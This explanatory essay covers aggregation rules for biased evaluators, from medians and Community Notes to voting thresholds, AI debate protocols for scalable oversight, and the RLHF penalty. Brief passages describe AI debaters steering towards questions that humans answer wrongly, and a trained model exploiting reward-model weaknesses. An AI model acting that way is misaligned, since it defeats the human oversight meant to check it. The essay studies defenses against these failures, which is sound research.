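In the first row the scores are five 6s and two 9s. Trimming leaves one of the 9s, while the median is 6. The second row is the mirror image, and the rules do equally well there. In the third row most of the panel leans the same way, and the median is the worst of the three rules because it contains the full bias. When everyone leans by the same amount, as in the last row, the choice of rule makes no difference.

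The median therefore requires that fewer than half of the evaluators lean the same way. A trimmed mean that drops k scores from each end requires that no more than k lean in either direction. Dropping two from each end would have given 6 in each of the first two rows, and dropping three would leave only the median.

These figures make both rules look better than they are, because the unbiased evaluators agree exactly. If everyone's scores also contain noise with a standard deviation of 1, two evaluators who lean up by 3 will usually take the top two places, so the panel's middle score will be the fourth lowest of the five unbiased scores instead of the third. On average the median is then about 6.5 and the trimmed mean about 6.7, against 6.86 for the ordinary mean. The median is also less precise than the mean when nobody is biased. If the noise is normally distributed, a large panel needs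 about 57% more evaluators for its median to be as precise as a mean.

For approvals, the median of the yes and no votes is the majority vote, the rule used by the robot panels described earlier.

A balanced panel has equal numbers of evaluators from groups that are likely to lean in opposite directions, such as supporters of two political parties. The developer doesn't need to know which group will be too generous to a particular output. But averaging removes the bias only if the two groups are wrong by equal and opposite amounts. Suppose the correct score is 6. If three evaluators score 3 points too high and three score 3 points too low, the average is 6. If three are unbiased and three score 3 points too low, the mean and the median are both 4.5, so half the bias remains.

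Some evidence supports using balanced panels to judge news. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which small, politically balanced groups of online workers rated the accuracy of headlines, and their ratings predicted whether most professional fact-checkers would call a headline true. Political sympathy is an obvious source of bias in that task, but a panel balanced by party could still strongly favour long answers when it rates a chatbot.

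### Evaluators who exaggerate

The median also gives evaluators less reason to exaggerate. Suppose six evaluators give an output 6 and the seventh wants the result to be as close to 7 as possible. Under the mean, an honest 7 moves the result only to 6.14, so the seventh evaluator does better by giving a 10, which moves it to 6.57. Under the median, the result is 6 either way. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that under the median nobody gains by misreporting if each person has one preferred result and likes others less the further they are from it.

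*Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) describes two laboratory experiments on this idea, both about dividing a budget between projects. In one, more people reported honestly under the median than under the mean. In the other, people always misreported, but their misreports were closer to their real preferences when the experimenters trimmed more of the extreme reports.

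Trimming only the highest and lowest scores leaves some reward for exaggeration. For example, the scores 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 and 7 have a mean, trimmed mean and median of 6. If an evaluator changes one of the 6s to a 9, the trimmed mean discards the 9 but now keeps both 7s, so it rises to 6.2. The ordinary mean rises to 6.43 and the median stays at 6.

### Freeski judges before and after trimming

Krumer and his co-authors looked for the same effect outside the laboratory, in freeski halfpipe. In this Olympic sport, skiers perform tricks along a large channel of snow, and judges score each run from 0 to 100. Before the 2018/19 season, the result was the average of five judges' scores. From that season on, six judges, or occasionally seven, scored each run, and the highest and lowest scores no longer counted. The judges on a panel must all come from different countries, so at most one can share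 a skier's nationality.

The data contain 29,383 scores for 5,305 runs between 2012/13 and 2023/24. On a panel of five, an unbiased judge would give a compatriot the highest score 20% of the time. The actual figures before trimming were 28.1% in men's competitions and 27.9% in women's. On the later panels of six, the unbiased rate is 16.7%, and the actual figures were 19.4% for men and 21.2% for women. Only the women's figure was still significantly above the unbiased rate.

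A regression then compared each compatriot's score with the other judges' scores for the same run, allowing for how strict each judge was in each season. The results are in points on the 100-point scale:

| Competitions | Favouritism without trimming | Favouritism with trimming | Change (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.365 | 0.125 | −0.240 (0.168) |
| Men's | 0.343 | 0.107 | −0.236 (0.174) |
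| Men's finals | 0.635 | 0.105 | −0.530 (0.220) |
| Women's | 0.384 | 0.171 | −0.213 (0.259) |
| Women's finals | 0.477 | 0.468 | −0.009 (0.495) |

Favouritism was statistically significant before the change and not afterwards, which Krumer and colleagues take as support for trimming. But the fall itself was not statistically significant across all competitions. Favouritism fell by an estimated two thirds, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −0.57 to +0.09, so the data are also compatible with no change. The fall was significant in men's finals, while the estimate for women's finals is close to zero and very imprecise.

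The larger panels might explain part of the difference. The regression compares the compatriot's score with the average of the other judges' scores, so an extra judge who gives the same high score as the compatriot would narrow the gap even if no judge behaved differently. Krumer and colleagues calculate that this could reduce the measured favouritism by at most 20%, much less than the estimated fall of 66%. Panel size therefore can't account for a fall as large as the estimate, but a 20% fall is also well inside the confidence interval.

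Another possible cause is an automatic alert, in use since about the 2019/20 season, that warns the head judge when neighbouring scores are far apart. A judge who wanted to favour a compatriot might hold back to avoid triggering it. However, the judges' scores for a given run did not become more similar after the alert was introduced, which counts against this explanation. No competitions continued without trimming in the later seasons, so the study cannot separate the effect of trimming from the effects of other changes.

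If trimming did change how judges scored, the reason may be concern for their reputations, since the published results mark every discarded score and everyone can see whose score was extreme. A developer who trims evaluations without telling the evaluators can expect only the arithmetic benefit. Either way, the evidence covers only individual bias, with one partial judge among five or six, and not bias that the judges share.

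### Taking the majority on each part

When an evaluation has several parts, the order in which the developer combines them can matter as much as the rule. Baumann and Singleton (2024), in *They were robbed! Scoring by the middlemost to attenuate biased judging*, study this in boxing, where three judges usually score a professional bout of up to 12 rounds. At present, each judge votes for the boxer who won more rounds on that judge's card, and the majority of judges decides the bout. Baumann and Singleton propose letting the majority decide each round and awarding the bout to whoever wins more rounds.

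Under the present rule, a partisan judge can secure one of the three votes by giving the favourite just over half the rounds, choosing the closest ones to avoid criticism. The proposed rule counts a round given to the favourite only if another judge agrees.

In their simulations, one of three judges favours the boxer in the blue corner but dislikes being criticised for bad decisions, and every judge misperceives a tenth of the rounds. When each boxer truly won six rounds, the blue boxer won 47.0% of bouts under the present rule and the red boxer won 11.2%. Under the proposed rule, the blue boxer won 13.4% and the red boxer 19.3%. Likewise, when a panel compares two AI systems on twelve tasks, taking the majority on each task before counting the tasks gives a single partisan evaluator less control over the overall winner, whichever system that evaluator favours.

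### Votes from evaluators with known sympathies

Evaluators may also undervalue whatever is unlike themselves. Feldman, Mansour and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Committees for Mitigating Biases*, take the example of academics who prefer job candidates from their own part of the field. They place evaluators and candidates on a line from 0 to 1, which might run from applied to theoretical research. An evaluator at position e grades a candidate of quality q at position c as

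q − |e − c|

and votes for the candidate with the highest grade. The person running the committee sees only the votes and the positions, and wants to keep the regret small, which here means the difference in quality between the best candidate and the one chosen.

Suppose three candidates are at 0, 0.5 and 1, with qualities 0, 1 and 1.4. An evaluator at 0.4 grades the middle candidate 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and the right one 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8. Every evaluator at or to the left of 0.5 prefers the middle candidate by the same 0.1. If most of the committee is in that range, the majority chooses the middle candidate and the regret is 1.4 − 1 = 0.4. If most of the committee is to the right of 0.5, swapping the qualities of the two outer candidates gives the same regret. Any committee, however large, can therefore lose 0.4 under majority voting.

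The positions make it possible to learn more from the same votes. An evaluator who votes for one candidate over another reveals a limit on the difference in their qualities. With five evaluators spread along the line, the votes in this example would be:

| Evaluator's position | Vote | Right-hand candidate's quality minus the middle candidate's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Middle | At most 0.5 |
| 0.2 | Middle | At most 0.5 |
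| 0.4 | Middle | At most 0.5 |
| 0.6 | Right | At least 0.3 |
| 0.8 | Right | At least −0.1 |

Three of the five evaluators vote for the middle candidate, but the limits show that the right-hand candidate is better by 0.3 to 0.5. The deciding evidence is the vote of the evaluator at 0.6, who chooses the right-hand candidate despite being much closer to the middle one. The left-hand candidate cannot be the best, because even the evaluator at the same position prefers the middle one.

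When the votes leave some doubt, the minimum-regret rule chooses the candidate whose largest possible regret is smallest. Without the evaluator at 0.6, the right-hand candidate could be anywhere from 0.1 worse to 0.5 better than the middle one. Choosing the right-hand candidate therefore risks a regret of up to 0.1, while choosing the middle one risks up to 0.5, so the rule still picks the right-hand candidate, even though three of the four votes go against it.

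Spacing evaluators evenly along the line can make the regret as small as desired, but the committee may have to be very large. For three candidates, the general formula in Feldman and colleagues guarantees a regret of at most 0.1 with 120 evaluators, or with 14,400 if people differ on two independent features instead of one. Smaller committees may be enough, particularly if the organiser knows the candidates' positions before choosing the evaluators. Feldman and colleagues also suggest hiding irrelevant information, such as a candidate's family status, so that evaluators have fewer features to favour.

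These results are theoretical and have not been tested on real committees. The rule treats the two ends of the line alike, but it assumes that everyone penalises distance by exactly the same amount per unit and that votes contain no noise. A single careless vote could produce a false limit and change the winner. A developer would first have to measure evaluators' sympathies on other outputs, and would rarely know them as precisely as the rule requires.

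### Agreement between groups that usually disagree

A less demanding approach is to approve only what opposing groups both support. If the developer knows each evaluator's group, the simplest version ranks outputs by their lowest approval rate in any group. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) used this rule as one of two methods in a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Pol.is, an online tool for public deliberation, multiplies the groups' approval rates instead, according to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026).

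Suppose 90% of one group and 30% of another approve output X, while 55% of each approve output Y. Averaging the two groups' rates ranks X first, by 60% to 55%. Comparing only the lower rate for each output ranks Y first, by 55% to 30%, and so does multiplying the rates, by 0.30 to 0.27. Swapping the groups' names would not change any of these results, so the developer doesn't have to decide which group is biased.

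Community Notes does something similar without knowing the groups in advance. Twitter, now X, launched it in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. Wojcik and colleagues, who developed the method at Twitter, predict each rating r, which is 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful, as a sum:

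r = μ + a + s + f × g

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and a is the rater's leniency. The rater's position on an axis of disagreement is f, and the note's lean along the same axis is g. The note's score, s, is the support that the other terms do not explain.

A computer adjusts all the values until the predictions are as close as possible to the ratings. Raters who have liked the same notes end up with positions on the same side of a dividing line, though nobody specifies what that line is about. The fitting procedure also penalises large values, with a penalty five times as large on the intercepts μ, a and s as on f and g. The model therefore explains support by the raters' positions where it can, and raises s only for the support that is left.

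For example, set μ to 0.5 and a to 0, and suppose raters stand at either +1 or −1. If many raters from both sides find a note helpful, no lean can explain their agreement, so s must be close to 0.5. If only raters at +1 have rated the note, and all found it helpful, then s + g must come to about 0.5. The combination with the smallest total penalty has g five times as large as s, so the note scores only 0.08. In the original version, a note needed a score of at least 0.40 to be shown, so the first note would appear and the second would not, although every rating of both was favourable.

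Which side of the dividing line is called positive has no effect on the score. Reversing the sign of every position and every lean leaves each product f × g unchanged, because (−f) × (−g) = f × g, so s doesn't change either. For this reason, *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) warns against reading positive and negative values as named political camps. The same kind of ambiguity earlier made it impossible to choose a correction, but here it is harmless because the rule removes the lean in either direction without requiring a judgment about which side is right.

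The midpoint of the line is also ambiguous, and this ambiguity does affect the scores. Adding a constant k to every rater's position and subtracting k × g from every note's score leaves every predicted rating unchanged. The penalties determine what counts as neutral by pulling positions towards zero, so the mix of people who take part can influence where the middle lies.

### What evaluations of Community Notes found

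Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes on Twitter users who were not contributors. In a December 2021 survey, people who saw notes chosen by this method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be favourable, the reduction was 22%. Respondents also found the new method's notes more helpful, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans.

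The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage, because the team used this survey to choose among eight candidate methods, and the method that scores best tends to have been lucky. In a new survey in April 2022, the chosen method's notes reduced agreement by 26%, but that survey didn't include the earlier rule, so the two can't be compared cleanly. In a separate experiment on Twitter, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the posts. This is evidence that notes work, but not that this rule selects them better than another would.

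These results cannot show how many good notes the rule misses, since nobody knows the true quality of every note. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran the published algorithm on simulated ratings of notes whose quality was set in advance. When 2,000 raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. With a realistic pattern of ratings, averaging about 92 per note, it left more than 40% of them unpublished in every condition, even though all the raters were honest.

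More than 80% of helpful notes went unpublished when raters differed greatly in leniency, and almost 80% of published notes were unhelpful when the notes were highly polarised. Both kinds of error rose when raters mostly chose notes from their own side. In further simulations, the method failed completely when about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes. The exact percentages depend on the simulated raters, but the contrast between full and sparse ratings suggests that a developer should assign outputs to evaluators instead of letting them choose, and should get many ratings per output from both sides.

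Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters who track quality well, so that fewer ratings are needed. In a test on heavily rated notes from the months before the 2024 US election, their method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than the standard one to reach the same accuracy. Without a true measure of quality, though, the model gives more weight to raters who agree with the quality estimates it has learned from everyone's ratings. If most raters share a mistake, this would give more influence to those who make it most reliably.

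### Biases on both sides of the line

No rule of this kind removes a bias that both groups share. Suppose raters on both sides find notes more helpful when they sound confident, and this adds 0.2 to their ratings. The product f × g has opposite signs for raters at +1 and −1, so it cannot represent an increase that is the same for both, and the increase goes into the note's score. A confident note that deserves 0.25 then scores 0.45 and passes the threshold of 0.40. If raters were too generous to all notes equally, the general term μ would absorb the bias and the ranking would not change, but the model cannot distinguish a bias towards a feature that only some notes have from a difference in quality.

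The opposite error occurs when a note is accurate but one group rejects it out of loyalty. The model attributes the disagreement to lean and gives the note a low score. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that the method might fail to select good notes on the most divisive subjects, though they report that it had found some on contentious political and health topics.

It also matters how evaluators are divided. Community Notes divides them along a single line, which suits American politics, where according to Goyal and colleagues one dimension accounts for over 83% of the variation in congressional votes. Evaluators of AI outputs may divide over length, tone or caution instead, and a single line cannot remove all of these biases at once. A developer who suspects a particular bias, such as a preference for longer answers, could show evaluators short and long versions of the same answers, group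 the evaluators by which version they prefer, and then approve only outputs that both groups support. This is possible only if the pool contains enough people without that preference to form a second group.

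## Rules that make approval harder than rejection

Medians and trimmed means treat errors in both directions alike, whereas an asymmetric rule makes one outcome harder to reach than the other, for example by approving an output only if four of five evaluators vote for it. Developers might choose such a rule because wrongly approving an output does more damage than wrongly rejecting it, or because they think the evaluators are lenient.

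Suspected leniency is a poor reason to make approval harder than rejection when the direction of bias is unknown. Requiring an extra vote to approve corrects for leniency, so if the evaluators are strict, it adds to their error. A difference in harm between wrong approvals and wrong rejections is a better reason, because it depends on what happens after the decision and stays the same whichever way the evaluators lean.

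### How sure to be before approving

Let P be the probability that an output is safe, given everything the developer knows about it. If a wrong approval costs A and a wrong rejection costs R, approving has an expected cost of (1 − P)A and rejecting has an expected cost of P × R. Approving is cheaper when

P > A/(A + R)

If a wrong approval and a wrong rejection are equally bad, the developer should approve any output that is more likely to be safe than not. If a wrong approval is ten times as bad, the developer should approve only when the probability that the output is safe exceeds 10/11, or about 91%, which means odds of more than ten to one.

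The number of votes needed to reach those odds depends on the evaluators and on how common unsafe outputs are. Suppose 20% of outputs are unsafe, each of five evaluators approves 80% of safe outputs and 20% of unsafe ones, and their votes on any given output are independent. Before anyone votes, the odds that an output is safe are four to one. Each approval multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.20 = 4, and each rejection divides them by 4. Three approvals and two rejections therefore give odds of 16 to one, while two approvals and three rejections give even odds.

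A simple majority is therefore enough for this panel, even though a wrong approval is ten times as bad as a wrong rejection. The developer would need a fourth vote only if a wrong approval were more than 16 times as bad, or if unsafe outputs were more common. If half of all outputs were unsafe, three votes out of five would give odds of only four to one that an output is safe.

### A panel that may be lenient or strict

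Now suppose the developer doesn't know how the evaluators lean. They may be unbiased, as above. They may be lenient, approving 90% of safe outputs and 35% of unsafe ones, or strict, approving 65% and 10%. The expected cost per output is

0.2 × 10 × (chance of approving an unsafe output) + 0.8 × 1 × (chance of rejecting a safe one)

With three votes required, the unbiased panel approves 5.8% of unsafe outputs and rejects 5.8% of safe ones, so its expected cost is 0.116 + 0.046 = 0.162. The same calculation gives the other costs:

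| Votes required | Unbiased | Lenient | Strict | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 0.162 | 0.477 | 0.205 | 0.304 |
| Four of five | 0.224 | 0.173 | 0.458 | 0.253 |
| Five of five | 0.538 | 0.338 | 0.707 | 0.502 |

Regret is a rule's extra loss compared with the best rule for the panel's actual bias. Requiring three votes is best if the panel is unbiased or strict, but has a regret of 0.304 if it is lenient. Requiring four votes is best if the panel is lenient, and has a regret of 0.061 if it is unbiased and 0.253 if it is strict. Requiring unanimity has a higher loss than requiring four votes in every column, so it is never the best choice here, whatever one believes about the direction of the bias.

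A developer who wants to limit the largest regret would require four votes. If the panel must be either lenient or strict, and the probability of leniency is q, four votes have the lower expected cost when

0.304q > 0.253(1 − q)

which means that q must be above about 45%. A developer who thinks the two equally likely should therefore ask for the fourth vote. But the advantage is fragile. If the panel is equally likely to be unbiased, lenient or strict, the average costs are 0.282 for three votes and 0.285 for four, which is practically a tie.

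Requiring a fourth vote is attractive only because one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If both were equally bad, requiring three votes would be better for all three panels. Even the lenient panel makes mistakes on 5.4% of outputs when approval requires three votes and 7.6% when it requires four, because most outputs are safe and the extra vote mainly blocks safe ones.

These figures assume that evaluators vote independently. Suppose one unsafe output in twenty fools all five evaluators, perhaps because it contains a plausible but false explanation. Even a unanimity rule would approve these outputs, which would add between 0.09 and 0.10 to the unbiased panel's cost under each of the three rules.

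### A veto chosen with human labels

A veto can work well when the developer has measured which way the evaluators lean. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 AI judges check AI-written feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Most judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote was also lenient, rejecting 19.2% of the invalid feedback.

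The researchers then rejected any piece of feedback that at least four of the 14 judges had marked invalid. The correct-rejection rate rose to 30.9%, while the hit rate was 95.5%. When they estimated what share of each model's feedback was valid, the veto reduced their largest error from 4.8 percentage points to 2.8.

The veto still let through more than two thirds of the invalid feedback. The estimates were close because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. At the rates above, the judges would wrongly approve about 5% of all feedback and wrongly reject about 4%, so the two errors nearly cancel. The rule would be much less helpful to a developer deciding whether to show a student a particular piece of feedback.

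Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they used human labels to choose the threshold of four. Without labels, they could not have known that four was better than two or seven, or that the judges needed a veto. They found the labels more useful for estimating each judge's error rates directly than for choosing a threshold, and doing so reduced the largest error to 1.2 points.

A veto and a supermajority treat missing votes differently. In their data, 9.7% of the judges' verdicts were initially missing, mostly because of formatting errors. A missing vote counts as no objection under a veto, but it counts against approval under a rule that requires, say, ten approvals out of 14. The supermajority did slightly worse on this material, nearly all of which was valid. But where a wrong approval would do serious harm, a developer might reasonably prefer missing votes to count against approval.

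### Evaluators who adapt to the rule

Evaluators who know the approval threshold may vote differently when it changes. Changing it may therefore be no safer than trying to make evaluators more sceptical, as Recchia and colleagues did, even though it seems to leave their judgments alone. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) studied how jurors vote when a conviction must be unanimous. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the other jurors vote to convict, and a juror who takes this into account may vote to convict despite having doubts.

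The same reasoning applies to the unbiased panel of five if approval must be unanimous. Suppose an output looks unsafe to one evaluator. That person's vote changes the outcome only if the other four have approved, and four approvals with one bad impression would give odds of 256 to one that the output is safe. Since ten to one is enough for approval, the evaluator should approve. But if everyone always reasoned this way, the panel would approve everything and the other votes would no longer be evidence of safety.

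In game theory, the likely result is an equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing how they vote. Here, each evaluator approves about 36% of the outputs that look unsafe. This weakens the evidence from the other four approvals just enough to make the odds exactly ten to one when the last evaluator has a bad impression. The effect on a unanimous panel is large:

| Size of panel and way of voting | Unsafe outputs approved | Safe outputs approved |
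|---|---|---|
| Five, each following their own impression | 0.03% | 33% |
| Five, allowing for the rule | 2.8% | 51% |
| Twelve, allowing for the rule | 3.9% | 48% |
| Very many, allowing for the rule | 4.6% | 46% |

Larger unanimous panels therefore make more mistakes of both kinds. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that requiring unanimity can make both errors likely, and that the probability of convicting an innocent person may rise with the size of the jury. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, a later paper on the same model, points out that people who think it worse to convict the innocent than to acquit the guilty will naturally want to require more votes for conviction, but that doing so may not protect the innocent as much as they expect.

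The problem is much smaller with less extreme rules. If approval requires three votes, a vote matters when the other four are split evenly, so it makes sense for evaluators to follow their own impressions. If approval requires four votes, evaluators in equilibrium would approve only about 5% of the outputs that look unsafe, and the expected loss would hardly change.

Experimental evidence partly supports the theory. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) put people in groups of three or six to make a jury-like decision. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted to "convict" even when their private information pointed to innocence. But the groups made fewer wrong convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the theory's prediction. The same can happen in the panel of five, where unanimity with strategic voting lets through 2.8% of unsafe outputs and a simple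 majority lets through 5.8%. Strategic voting in a small panel can thus weaken the protection unanimity gives without removing it. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* extends the theory to jurors who can communicate and to trials that end without a verdict.

Evaluators may also adapt to the voting rule when each is responsible for a different aspect of an output, such as its accuracy or its safety. *Biased Experts, Majority Rule, and the Optimal Composition of Committee* (Name Correa and Yildirim, 2020) models a project with several aspects, each of which only one expert can judge. An expert votes yes if the quality of that aspect exceeds a personal standard. The paper proves that this standard falls as the rule requires more yes votes, because an expert whose vote is decisive can infer that more colleagues approved. Only experts who care about no other aspect keep the same standard under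 every rule.

For example, if five experts care about all the aspects equally and each aspect's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, the model gives a standard of 0 when three votes are required, −1/3 when four are required and −2/3 when all five are. The committee would then approve 50%, 46% and 40% of projects. If the experts kept their standards at 0, it would approve 50%, 19% and 3%. In this model, experts undo most of the effect of a stricter rule by lowering their standards.

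People in a laboratory adapted less completely. Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2021), in *Context and Aggregation*, recruited 176 participants to accept or reject images of a red circle. The circle's size and position determined whether an image was good or bad, and participants learned to tell them apart by practising on 100 images. They then judged 200 more for payment, either alone or in pairs. In some pairs both people had to accept an image, while in others either could accept it. These are the results for the basic version of each arrangement over the last 50 images:

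| Rule | Images accepted | Good images rejected, as a share of all images | Bad images accepted, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 47% | 7.3% | 5.6% |
| Both must accept | 37% | 13.9% | 3.8% |
| Either may accept | 60% | 2.0% | 12.3% |

When both members of a pair had to accept an image, individuals became more lenient than people working alone, but not by enough to offset the stricter rule. They also became worse at telling good images from bad ones, which increased both kinds of error. Christensen and colleagues suggest this was because the pairs had less to learn from. The first person got no direct feedback, and the second saw only images that the first had accepted.

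When either person could accept alone, individuals did not compensate by becoming stricter. In one version, where the same person always went first, that person became more lenient. The researchers' explanation is that people notice their dependence on a partner more when acceptance requires both of them. Both rules therefore shifted the results in the intended direction, but people did not react to them in equal and opposite ways.

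The experiment covered only pairs who judged one after the other, and participants received feedback and were paid by results. People who rate AI outputs often learn neither the final decision nor whether they were right, so they may adapt less. A developer can measure the panel's hit rate and correct-rejection rate under the rule it will use, because rates measured while evaluators work alone may no longer hold once they know that one vote can block an output.

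### Letting a critic rewrite some of the answers

Some AI outputs are too complex for anyone to approve or reject as a whole. In AI debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct. They break the dispute into smaller questions until they reach one a person can judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from AISI, lists "good human input" among the assumptions needed for this to work, meaning that people must reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they judge.

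In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) tries to weaken this assumption. He supposes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. One AI system, Alice, defends a claim, and another, Bob, attacks it. Bob chooses a classifier that marks at most a fraction ε of questions. If the debate uses a human answer to a marked question, Bob may replace it with any answer he likes.

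This rule is asymmetric because only the attacker, Bob, can alter answers. The developer doesn't need to know which way people are biased, since Bob can change a yes to a no or a no to a yes, whichever hurts Alice more.

A full list of Bob's choices would be far too long to write down, because it would have to cover every question that anyone might ask. Irving therefore suggests using a saved copy of Bob as the classifier:

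1. Start with the question under debate.
2. Save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, who will decide whether to reject the human answer to any given question.
3. Return Cliff to the saved state before each use, so that his decisions cannot depend on what he was asked earlier.
4. Ask Cliff about a random sample of questions, to check that he doesn't reject too many.
5. Hold the debate, letting Bob set the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

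Both debaters continue from the point at which Cliff was saved, so they know how he will decide. The weakness is that Cliff must work out which answers would be worth attacking before the debate has shown where they matter. Irving considers building Cliff's decisions as the debate proceeds, but doesn't know how. Different branches of an argument may use the same human answer, so one cannot simply give each branch its own share of the permitted rejections.

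### What a win proves

If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any permitted set of changes. Suppose people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. Bob could then have chosen those questions and corrected the answers. Since Alice's argument wins whatever Bob chooses, it would also succeed if every human error were corrected.

This is a strong result, but it depends on the limit on human error being true, the method of argument being sound when the human answers are right, and Bob being good enough to find the damaging changes. Irving is less sure what happens with debaters of limited ability, though he expects something useful would remain true. A month later, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposed a form of debate for such debaters, but it still modelled human judgment as an oracle, which the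 debaters can consult without seeing how it works.

If Alice loses, the claim may still be true. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so that Bob can change 100 answers. An argument that needs 20 separate facts to be right fails if he changes the answer about any one of them. An argument that rests on a majority of 999 studies, 600 of them favourable, still holds after he changes 100 answers, because 500 favourable studies are still a majority. The rule protects against wrong approvals, but it also rejects true claims whose only support is a long chain of human judgments.

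*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which a debater can lose because her argument is fragile. Alice breaks a claim into smaller claims and says which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that a small enough number of errors among them would overturn her conclusion. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that one.

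In one example, Alice's conclusion holds if most papers in a field support it. If she says that two thirds of them do and the conclusion is false, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Checking a random paper from those she counted as support will therefore reveal a false claim at least a quarter of the time. But if she says that 50 of 99 papers support the conclusion, a single false claim is enough to make it false, and the chance of finding that claim falls to one in 50.

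These chances multiply across the levels of the argument. With three levels and a chance of one in four at each, a single debate exposes a false conclusion at least one time in 64, and 200 debates expose it about 96% of the time. Checking everything would require judging 99³ questions, or nearly a million. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it treats human judgment as an oracle.

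This protocol catches Alice's false statements more efficiently, but it doesn't protect against false answers from people. The human answer to the last question decides the debate, so a lie survives if people share the mistake it relies on. Irving's rule addresses this problem by letting Bob replace the human answer.

A related approach assumes that a small fraction of wrong answers cannot change the result. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) makes this assumption for checks in which a single AI system must prove its answer, and *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) makes the same assumption. *How to Avoid Debate* argues that, because people make mistakes, a result that a few wrong answers could reverse would not mean much. It suggests making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. But asking more people doesn't remove a bias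 they share, and rephrasing helps only if the bias depends on the wording.

### Which questions count towards the fraction

The fraction ε is meaningful only for a specified set of questions. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally face from those trained debaters end up asking. These could be very different, because debaters may learn to steer towards strange questions. If people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, a debate could consist almost entirely of questions from that 1%, so a good record on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee safety.

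The same set of questions has to define both the limit on human error and the limit on Bob's changes, and any choice of set has a drawback. Suppose the set contains ten million questions that people are equally likely to face, and ε is 1%, so Bob may change 100,000 answers. If the debate uses 500 answers, he can change all of them, and Alice cannot win unless her argument needs no human answers. A win would still prove what it should, but she could win on almost no claim that depends on human judgment.

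If the fraction refers instead to the 500 questions that the debate uses, Bob may change only five answers. Alice now has a reasonable chance, but the developer has to assume that people are right on at least 495 of these questions. Irving notes that one can always observe trained debaters to find out which questions they ask. How often people answer those questions correctly remains an assumption.

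Wei Dai, a researcher who commented on the post, raised a similar difficulty. He imagined a debate about whether a particular computer program ever stops running, with the people replaced by a perfect source of answers to such questions. The answers relevant to that program would be a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs, so Bob could change all of them. Alice could then win only if she could prove her claim without using the source. Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy was, and asked whether Bob chooses his classifier after seeing the question. In the version with Cliff, the question comes first. Irving's reply did not discuss the analogy.

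### Choosing the fraction

Dai also asked how anyone could set ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known correct answer. One of Irving's two suggestions was to compare ordinary answers with those of a team that has more expertise and time. Such a team can sometimes answer more accurately, so the comparison gives some indication of how often people are wrong. This requires knowing which questions to sample, which Irving calls hard. The better-resourced team may also share the bias, which is the usual weakness of trusted labels.

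Irving's other suggestion is to set ε as high as possible without preventing important work. The developer would choose a kind of work, such as AI safety research, raise ε until the rule began to prevent progress, then lower it a little. Irving admits that this option "isn't amazing". The resulting ε could still be smaller than the true rate of human error, and then a win would no longer prove that the claim survives correction of those errors.

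Other methods have the same gap. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives guarantees for people who check an AI system's claims themselves. But whoever uses the method must supply limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly.

A single limit may also be too simple. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on Irving's post, pointed out that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and that many of these mistakes are close to random. Manipulation can produce errors in a predictable direction. An error rate measured with rested evaluators and neutral questions could therefore underestimate how often they err in a debate where a capable AI system is trying to persuade them.

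## Using the ratings to train a model

Training a model on biased ratings spreads the bias to everything the model produces afterwards, whereas using the ratings only to accept or reject outputs limits the bias to the outputs that people judge. Training can also turn a slight preference among evaluators into a strong tendency in the model.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a language model to score highly with a reward model, but penalises it for departing from its starting point. Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that without the penalty, the language model might exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving.

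Let R(y) be the reward for output y, π₀(y) its probability under the starting model, and π(y) its probability after training. Training maximises

average of R(y) − β × average of log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where both averages are over the trained model's outputs and β is the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot help, so R(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every output. This gives

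π(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)/Z

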